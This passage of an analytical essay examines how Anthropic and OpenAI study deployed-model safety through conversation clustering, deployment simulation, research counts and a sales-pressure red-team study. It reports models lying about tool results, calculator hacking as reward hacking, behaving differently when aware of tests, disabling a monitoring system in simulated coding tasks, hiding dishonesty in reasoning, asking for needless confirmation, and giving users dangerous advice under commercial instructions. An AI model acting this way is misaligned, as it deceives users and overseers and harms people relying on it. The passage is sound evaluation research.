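| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustration, and 0.076% of that would be 76,000 conversations. The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms. The share was less than 1% for conversations about software, which made up around 40% of use.

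The ratings seem reasonably reliable but not precise. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly generous test on a four-level scale. The first filter also missed a little over a tenth of the relevant conversations. The two bottom rows of the table are probably underestimates, because users who regret a decision a month later seldom return to the same chat to say so.

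To see whether users minded, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of harm. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share fell well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them expressed regret in the chat.

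This doesn't prove that people prefer such replies, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. But thumbs-downs would have been a poor way for a company to find this problem.

The researchers also tested Anthropic's preference model, which is like the one OpenAI trained to predict people's rankings for InstructGPT. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the replies that the model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. This suggests that more training on the same signal won't fix the problem.

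In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common during 2025, especially after May. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out around then, but the rise was gradual, and users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

Critics complain that AI companies publish little about the harms that occur when people use their models. This study is an exception, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it because the results are awkward for the company. The study required a large number of real users, but it is not clear that they had to be paying customers.

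### What the traffic leaves out

Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, which may be what matters most for a very capable model. It also cannot prove that a kind of abuse is absent, because an abuser may disguise it or spread it over several requests.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that abusers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. If someone plans a fraud with one company's model and writes the emails with another's, each company sees only part of the fraud, and that part may look innocent. No company sees work done with a downloaded model on the abuser's own computer. A ban may also just send the abuser to another product, but it appears in the company's records as a success.

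A chat log usually ends before any harm occurs. Anthropic can see that Claude drafted a break-up message, but not whether the user sent it, unless the user says so. The companies partly make up for this with tips from partners and public information. Similarly, OpenAI learned things from bereaved families that were not in its logs.

Clio can also overstate problems. Anthropic warned its outside research partners that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by letting the model answer "none". The instructions for describing groups of conversations also slightly favour descriptions of harm.

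### Why a count of bans is not a rate of misuse

The number of accounts a company bans depends on how much misuse there is and how much of it the company catches. Ignoring mistaken bans,

bans = abusive accounts × share caught.

Anthropic's 832 banned accounts don't show how many accounts were abusive. The total would be 1,040 if Anthropic caught 80% of them, and 4,160 if it caught 20%. If bans doubled the next year, misuse might have doubled, or it might have stayed the same while the detectors became twice as good. One person may also run fifty accounts, so the number of banned accounts may differ from the number of people behind them. Calculating a rate would require dividing by the number of accounts Anthropic could check, which is different from its number of customers.

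Threat reports are even less suitable for estimating a rate, because companies choose the cases they find interesting. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, started from a random sample, so their disempowerment figures do estimate how common the problem was among consumer conversations that week, subject to the model's mistakes.

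A company could estimate misuse in the same way, by thoroughly investigating a random sample of accounts. That would be expensive and would mean reading many innocent people's conversations, since most of the accounts would not involve misuse.

### The products covered in 2026

The original Clio results and the disempowerment study came from individual consumers' conversations. In Anthropic's 2026 studies with outside researchers, the tool drew on conversations in the Claude app and in Claude Code, its programming tool, from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. The Claude Code sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The studies excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. Because they leave out many paying customers and include people who pay nothing, they are weaker evidence that selling a model teaches safety.

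In 2024, safety investigations also covered some of the traffic on Anthropic's own API, but not trusted organisations whose contracts said that Anthropic would keep none of their data. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for Fable and Mythos, even for customers with zero-retention arrangements and those who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Other models stayed under the old terms. Anthropic doesn't necessarily search the data it keeps, but investigators can now look back at what a suspicious customer did with the strongest models.

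The outside studies also produced some evidence for the value of studying commercial traffic. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people given free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude conversations, because WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. A free research service may attract a different mix of users from an established product, so researchers who study only its conversations may miss problems that occur mainly in serious work.

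### The cost in privacy

When Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024, it did not train its models on users' conversations by default. From August 2025, consumers had to opt out if they did not want their chats used for training, according to the law firm Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic also began to keep new and resumed chats for five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days if not. It keeps ratings and other feedback for five years. The company said that this would help it develop models and make them safer, that it filters or obscures sensitive data, and that it doesn't sell users' data.

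Opting out later does not remove a person's chats from models that Anthropic has already trained. When an automatic system flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. A false alarm therefore harms privacy. If someone's CV sets off a detector, for example, Anthropic could keep it for two years.

Anthropic's safety reason for keeping chats longer has some merit. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether disempowerment was becoming more common. Anthropic had not kept ordinary chats long enough, so the researchers had to use chats that people had chosen to rate, which may contain more problems than usual. A company can also replay old conversations with a new model before releasing it. But the main disempowerment figures came from a single week of chats, so 30 days' storage would have been plenty. The search for spam networks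 doesn't obviously need five years of storage either.

The policy also ties long-term storage to training, although a company could store a chat for safety research without training on it. The long-term record excludes users who refuse training, so a study of changes over several years would cover only people who agreed or never changed the setting. If more private or more vulnerable people tend to opt out, the study would miss some of the people most important to include.

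## Using past ChatGPT conversations to predict how a new model will fail

OpenAI uses a method it calls deployment simulation to learn some of what a release would reveal about a new model before releasing it. The company takes real conversations between users and an existing model, has the new model write the next reply, and checks that reply for faults. No user receives the new replies, so a bad one harms nobody.

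Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their study is the most direct measurement so far of what production traffic adds to safety testing, because they could compare their forecasts with the new model's actual behavior after release. Two of the researchers, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had also worked on the 2024 study that trained models on simulated users' ratings.

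### How the simulation works

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 about a tax form, got an answer and then asked a follow-up question. OpenAI takes five steps to find out how GPT-5.4 would behave with such users.

1. It picks user messages at random from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to that message. Here it might keep everything up to the follow-up question and discard GPT-5.2's reply to it.
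2. It gives the shortened conversation to GPT-5.4, which writes its own reply.
3. An automatic auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misalignment that OpenAI is not yet tracking.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, settles the instructions for detecting each one, and measures how often each appears. These rates are the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same detectors on the real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

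The predicted rate of a kind of misbehaviour *c*, written *r_c*(X→Y), is the share of the new model X's replies that show *c* when X continues conversations that people had with the old model Y. The realised rate, *r_c*(X), is the share that show *c* when people actually use X. Williams and colleagues mostly measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller. If the realised rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 per 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of two.

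The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation does not show how the user would have responded. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details automatically removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

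The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven involved content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or replies that reinforce delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they preregistered their forecasts, recording their predictions and statistical tests in advance. They filed one set before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set after the release, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The second set was therefore a fair test of the method, but OpenAI did not have it when it decided to release GPT-5.4.

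The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler ways to forecast. One was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The other was to use OpenAI's older "challenging prompts" tests, which it built around cases its existing models were handling badly. Those cases also came from production traffic, so the study compares a random sample of users' conversations with a hand-picked one, rather than comparing tests that use customers' data with tests that don't.

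| Preregistered hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The simulation predicts rates better than assuming no change | Not supported (p = 0.66) |
| The simulation predicts rates better than the challenging prompts | Better in 6 of 9 comparable categories (p = 0.047), but not a confirmed result |
| No new kind of misalignment occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies | Consistent with the evidence, since the audit found none |

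The p-value is the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large if the simulation had none, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Williams and colleagues found and corrected an error in the comparison with the challenging prompts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat that result as confirmed. The correction weakened the evidence for their own method, raising the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047, and they deserve credit for reporting it. The forecasts they had filed before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. OpenAI's public summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), described the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered but did not mention the later revision.

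The hypothesis about new misalignment depends on how good the audit is. The researchers assumed that the audit would find any new fault that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 replies. A fault with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such faults, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has shown that the audit can reliably detect a fault that appears in only ten of 700,000 replies.

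### Predicting increases and decreases

The simulation did best at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the kinds that the challenging prompts also covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 across the three newer models. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of these changes (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 kinds, including those the challenging prompts do not cover, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

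Three of the older tests' six mistakes concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism test, so it predicted no change, but the rate in real traffic rose, fell and rose again. A test that every model passes cannot show which model is worse, and using random traffic avoids that problem. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older tests in 7 of 10, a much smaller lead.

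The cut-off of 1.5 times also requires hindsight, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. If small changes count too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 comparable cases and the older tests were right in 16.

The forecasts of actual rates were more uneven. This table gives some of the best and worst for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's realised rate |
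|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. OpenAI could have used it to see that this fault was about to triple, which would have been impossible by assuming no change. But the simulation did not predict that replies encouraging emotional reliance would increase about two and a half times. This was one of the harms that OpenAI had promised to test for after the lawsuits of 2025.

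### Why assuming no change did as well

The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, yet it did slightly worse overall. The preregistered score penalises a forecast according to how surprising it makes the actual outcome. For a rare fault with predicted rate *p* and realised rate *q*, the penalty above that of a perfect forecast is approximately

*q* × ln(*q*/*p*) − *q* + *p*.

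With rates per 100,000 replies, the simulation's penalty for calculator hacking is about 73, because the observed rate *q* is 35.2 and the predicted rate *p* is 1.7. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the prediction gives a penalty of about 17. The simulation therefore did about 57 points worse on calculator hacking, calculated before rounding, and about 100 worse on made-up facts. It did about 97 better on lying about tools. The other 17 differences were much smaller, and the two large errors on fairly common faults cancelled the simulation's advantage elsewhere.

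Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and realised rates on a logarithmic scale, across all three newer models. Much of this correlation arises because some faults are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

Many rates barely changed between the two models, so the no-change forecast was hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that forecast for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A company should probably treat the simulation as a warning about which failures to investigate, and be wary of relying on the exact numbers.

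### The calculator error

ChatGPT can use a web browser. In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched for information. This usually does little damage, but it is dishonest and may lead a user to think the answer came from a source. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn reward in training without doing what its developers intended.

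The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release if OpenAI had used GPT-5.1 to replay conversations from GPT-5. This is useful evidence for premise 4 because it shows that old conversations can expose a fault the old model did not have. But it is only one example, the fault was relatively common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

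The same fault produced the study's largest error, which was for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a fall of about 85% when the rate in fact roughly tripled.

An error like this can arise in two ways. GPT-5.4's users may have had different conversations from GPT-5.2's users, or the simulation may not have reproduced the conditions in which ChatGPT really runs. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Leaving out the subscript *c*, the total error splits into two factors:

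*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4→5.2) = [*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4→5.2)].

The left-hand factor in the product is the error from unrealistic conditions, and the right-hand factor is the error from using the old model's conversations. Williams and colleagues found that using the old conversations put forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5 for any of the 20 faults. The calculator forecast was 21 times too low overall, so unrealistic conditions alone must have made it at least about eight times too low (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8).

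The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. It makes sense that a fault involving a browser would depend on how the tools are set up.

The limit of 2.5 is encouraging for premise 4 because it means conversations with GPT-5.2 were a reasonable substitute for conversations with GPT-5.4, at least for these faults. But the two models came out only about three months apart and served the same product. Rates also often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept changing the system prompt. Williams and colleagues concluded that replaying only the most recent conversations may be better.

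### Why replayed conversations look less like tests

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would with a customer. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. It can also grow during training. In one training run described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a model's rate of test awareness rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one.

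To see whether replayed conversations avoid the problem, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests.

GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious cues to recognize tests, such as exam-style questions or instructions to put code in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mainly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. A replayed conversation has few such cues because people wrote its messages for their own purposes.

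The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for places where it explicitly considered that someone might be testing its alignment. They found this in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from two groups of alignment tests. On this measure and two others, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

This is a clear advantage over artificial tests, but not necessarily over every older test. OpenAI noted that many of its tests also use production conversations and do not have this problem. The conventional tests in the comparison included a mathematics competition and standard coding exercises, which were not designed to look like ordinary use.

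### Public conversations as a substitute for private logs

Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's logs because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that contributors agreed to release. Researchers studying Claude had previously got misleading answers to some of their questions when they used WildChat.

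The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 random WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the researchers could also tell which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is modest, but surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old.

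In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat estimates and the real rates. When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at roughly the rate seen in ChatGPT. That match may have been partly luck, because the estimates were much worse for a group of six faults associated with tools and longer tasks, including calculator hacking. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

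Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error in misalignment estimates rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But estimates of how often a model hid its uncertainty got about three times worse, presumably because it is hard to tell what a model is hiding without seeing its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. No company could make this comparison with private logs, because competitors do not share theirs. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll were unsure why. Both methods may measure a general tendency to behave safely, or Petri's scores may depend more on ordinary failures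 than its designers intended. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies and may have favoured other OpenAI models, though a second OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking.

These results weaken the case that a company needs its own customers to predict how a new model will fail. A free service with willing participants supplied much of the same information, even though the age of its conversations put it at a disadvantage. A newer public collection with longer tasks might do considerably better, but it would still miss people who do not want strangers to read their conversations. That group may include many people in distress.

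Outsiders would also need the company to give them early access to a model so they could forecast its behaviour before release. To know how far to trust their forecasts, they would need the company to check them against its own traffic, as OpenAI did here.

### Later use in system cards

OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the company replayed GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5. It called the method "still experimental" and warned that some estimates had significant biases.

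OpenAI was more confident by July, when it published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, would produce about 40% more prohibited sexual content than GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It also forecast about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. The audit found no new kinds of misalignment and no sign of calculator hacking.

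OpenAI also adopted a check that might have exposed the calculator error in advance. It had GPT-5.5 replay its own past conversations and compared the results with GPT-5.5's real traffic. A company can do this before it releases the next model. The simulated and real results typically differed by a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misalignment. These figures measure how realistic the simulation was, not whether the forecasts for GPT-5.6 came true.

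The system card also did not compare OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. OpenAI had changed its methods too much since April for a fair comparison, and it promised to prioritize such comparisons in future. The gap is serious because, until OpenAI makes them, the published forecast lacks the validation that is supposed to be the method's fifth step.

OpenAI has also used the method to forecast how coding agents will behave when its own staff use them. Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats because an agent may edit files, run programs and contact other systems hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage OpenAI wants to predict, so another model simulates the tools. It has a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original transcript, examples of past tool responses, and read-only network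 access.

Williams and colleagues tested this approach using about 120,000 tasks. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With all the aids, the judge wrongly chose the simulated transcript 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it did so 11.6% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a similar simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is harder to interpret because Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every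 task in which either model had mentioned a test, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Astra's reasoning was also less likely than that of earlier models to reveal misbehaviour. The graders depend on that reasoning to tell a lie from an honest mistake. A falling rate of detected dishonesty could therefore mean either that a model is more honest or that its dishonesty is harder to detect, and replaying more conversations would not show which.

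### Which users and dangers the method misses

The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex, staff conversations, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and chats from people who had not allowed OpenAI to use them to improve its models. The results therefore provide little information about businesses that build GPT models into their own products, even though these businesses are among OpenAI's most commercial users. The researchers also did not report separate results for free and paying users, so the study is not evidence that charging for ChatGPT improved the forecasts.

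Deployment simulation also needs conversations with users who wanted similar things, either from an earlier release or from a public dataset such as WildChat. It can reduce the harm done by later models in a series, but it cannot justify releasing the first, because that model's users have to go through the conversations that later models will replay. Old chats will be a poor guide to what customers will ask of a new kind of product, such as an agent that manages people's bank accounts.

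The method is also poorly suited to detecting harm that builds up over weeks, because the new model writes only one reply in each replayed conversation. Suppose a new model is slightly warmer than the old one, and a lonely user gradually comes to depend on it. The earlier replies in each replayed conversation come from the old model, and the user's messages are reactions to those replies, so the method can't show the effect of hundreds of warmer ones. The forecasts also count bad replies rather than injuries, so a company would still have to learn from users, families or controlled trials how those replies affected people.

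The method also cannot reliably detect very rare faults. OpenAI said that in its experiments it could not measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting the estimates for the uneven sample. That would help only if the company could guess which conversations were risky.

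New abilities are a harder problem, because people seldom ask a model to do things they know it cannot do. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. Conversations with a weaker model would contain few serious attempts at such work, and criminals might change their methods once a stronger model came out. OpenAI presents the simulation as an addition to tests in which experts deliberately try to make a model do harm, and those tests matter more for dangers like these.

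## Which safety questions companies study, and who can check

OpenAI chose the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that its simulation counted, and someone at Anthropic decides which of Clio's groups to examine more closely. Critics think companies' need to sell their products influences such choices. This is easiest to test in published research, because anyone can count the papers.

### Counting 9,439 papers

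*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts the papers on generative AI that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers collected 9,439 papers from OpenAlex, a public research database, and from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They used keywords and then an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 on safety or reliability. They divided credit for joint papers by author, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half for OpenAI.

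They then searched all the titles and abstracts for words associated with eight high-risk subjects. 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. The companies produced just six papers' worth of research on behavioural risks, none of it on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI products in actual use.

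The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, including those about making models faster or better at translation. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, about one in six compared with one in eight. The gap between 4% and 6% is small. If companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 26 more papers on these subjects in just over five years.

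The differences between subjects are more informative. This table shows the study's counts as rates because the universities published more than twice as much in total.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
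| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Behavioural risks | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Companies published on accuracy (mostly made-up facts and coding errors) at twice the universities' rate, and on misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate. The first distortion would lead us to expect this pattern, because customers complain about wrong answers, while the people deceived by misinformation are often not customers.

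Behavioural risks don't fit the pattern, because universities, which don't sell chatbots, neglected them about as much as companies did. Medicine is also a doubtful case. The keywords were hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, and three of the six universities have medical schools, so the universities' lead in this area may only reflect who works there.

### Weaknesses of the count

The keywords match many papers that have nothing to do with harm. A paper on predicting share prices, for example, would count as research on a high-risk subject because it mentions finance. Only 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability, and the study's figures imply a share of roughly four in ten across all eight subjects.

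The keywords also miss some relevant research. The behavioural list contains sycophancy, persuasion, addictiveness and reward hacking, but not loneliness, attachment or suicide. OpenAI's study with the MIT Media Lab on emotional use of ChatGPT came out at about the time the count ended, and its title contains none of the listed words. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that the InstructGPT paper, which has 13,000 citations, seems to be absent from their data. They also left out system cards, where companies report many of their safety tests.

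The classification is hard to check because the paper names three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different places and reports no comparison with human readers. The label "pre-deployment" is also rather loose. When the researchers had AI models look more closely at the papers on testing, 15 to 35% turned out to deal substantively with products in use.

A more basic problem is that Google DeepMind wrote 63% of the corporate papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic together wrote 8%, or 126 papers. If 4% of those 126 covered high-risk subjects, that would be about five papers from the two companies that argue most openly for learning from release, which is too few to support much of a conclusion about either company.

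The count also ends in March 2025, before OpenAI's estimates of users in distress, Anthropic's study of disempowerment and the tests of deployment simulation, all of which concern real users. Companies may have started to fill the gap, or they may have published these studies because lawsuits and bad press left them little choice. Nobody seems to have repeated the count since.

### Profit and the fear of catastrophe

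Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on commercial incentives and on concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its product may lose customers and help people sue it. Concern about existential risk, in their view, directs attention to the model itself and to unlikely but catastrophic events, and away from the ordinary harms that products do now. They think this concern spread from the companies to universities.

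The second explanation weakens the claim that the pursuit of profit stops companies from studying long-term questions. A company that cared only about this year's sales would have little reason to publish research on whether models seek power. But the same research can serve both long-term safety and sales, as when work on long-term alignment produced the methods behind InstructGPT, which also made a better product. Readers therefore can't infer a company's motives from a large number of alignment papers.

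Delaney and colleagues (2024) had earlier surveyed only technical safety research before deployment, at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their survey cannot show whether companies neglect harm to users, but within long-term research they found few or no papers on several approaches, including the safety of many AI systems interacting with one another. They doubted that commercial incentives would change this. Strauss and colleagues, who reused part of their data, also found very little research on the safety of AI agents, despite a boom in selling them. Companies were therefore neglecting some long-term questions as well as some present ones.

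### Models told to put sales first

When a business builds a model into its shop, the AI company's customer is the business, not the shopper. The AI company therefore has a commercial reason to please the business if the two have opposing interests. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested whether models instructed to sell would protect a user. Petrova and Burden are researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies.

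The researchers wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each one, the model is a sales assistant with a list of products, and the most profitable products are also the most likely to harm the user. In one scenario, a diabetic user asks about a supplement full of sugar. The researchers ran every scenario at five levels of pressure. The instructions are neutral at the lowest level. At the next, they tell the model to help customers find suitable products, and at the highest, they state that "Revenue is the only metric" and forbid warnings that might make a buyer hesitate.

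They used Petri, Anthropic's testing tool. One Claude model played the user, and another scored the conversation from 1 (the tested model protected the user) to 10 (it complied fully with harmful instructions). They called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure.

| Model | Catastrophic failures in healthcare | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 17% |
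| Mistral Large | 40% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 39% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 54% | 41% |

In one severe failure, Grok 4.1 told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from seeing a doctor. In another, at the second-lowest level of pressure, it helped an influencer with 500,000 followers market a supplement as a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin.

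The title refers to the finding that models did not become more careful as the stakes rose. In five of the eight models, harmful behaviour was more common in the more dangerous scenarios. Part of this may come from the subject matter rather than the danger, since healthcare scenarios produced the worst average scores and are probably also among the most dangerous.

The table's failure rates may cover all five pressure levels, although its caption says they cover only the highest. The average score was 1.08 with neutral instructions and 504% higher, or about 6.5, at the highest level. An average that high is hard to reconcile with only about 22% of conversations scoring 7 or more. Claude Opus 4.5 was also both the judge and one of the models tested. Petrova and Burden compared its judgments with those of human raters and found good agreement (a correlation of 0.84) and almost no favouritism.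 That check would not reveal whether Anthropic had already trained Claude on similar conversations, which is possible because Petri is Anthropic's own tool.

Models also failed without commercial instructions. Under neutral instructions, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan a trip to Syria without her parents' knowledge, with a fake cultural programme and fake medical reports.

The results give mixed support to the argument about distortion. Most of the models served the business at the user's expense, and Petrova and Burden think safety training has concentrated on openly harmful requests and neglected this conflict. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell to businesses on a huge scale, and their models resisted best, so commercial pressure evidently doesn't stop a company from solving the problem.

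The study needed no customers or private data, but it doesn't measure how often real businesses write such instructions. If one shop assistant in ten thousand is told to hide warnings, the problem is minor, but if one in fifty is, many people are getting dangerous advice. OpenAI and Anthropic could look for such instructions in their API traffic, where their contracts allow it, but Petrova and Burden couldn't.

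### OpenAI drops its test for persuasion

A company's internal decisions are better evidence of its priorities than its papers. Outsiders could see one such decision on 15 April 2025, when OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the most severe dangers. The new version tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The previous version also tracked persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer test models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people, for instance to swing an election.

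OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes OpenAI's argument that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. Mowshowitz thought that including persuasion had been one of the best features of the old version, and one that other companies' frameworks lacked.

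Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn he wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An outside safety researcher, who asked to stay anonymous, defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to measure before release and vaguer than the danger of a chemical attack. This is a fair point, because talking someone out of a conspiracy theory is also persuasion, and a laboratory test can't easily separate good persuasion from bad.

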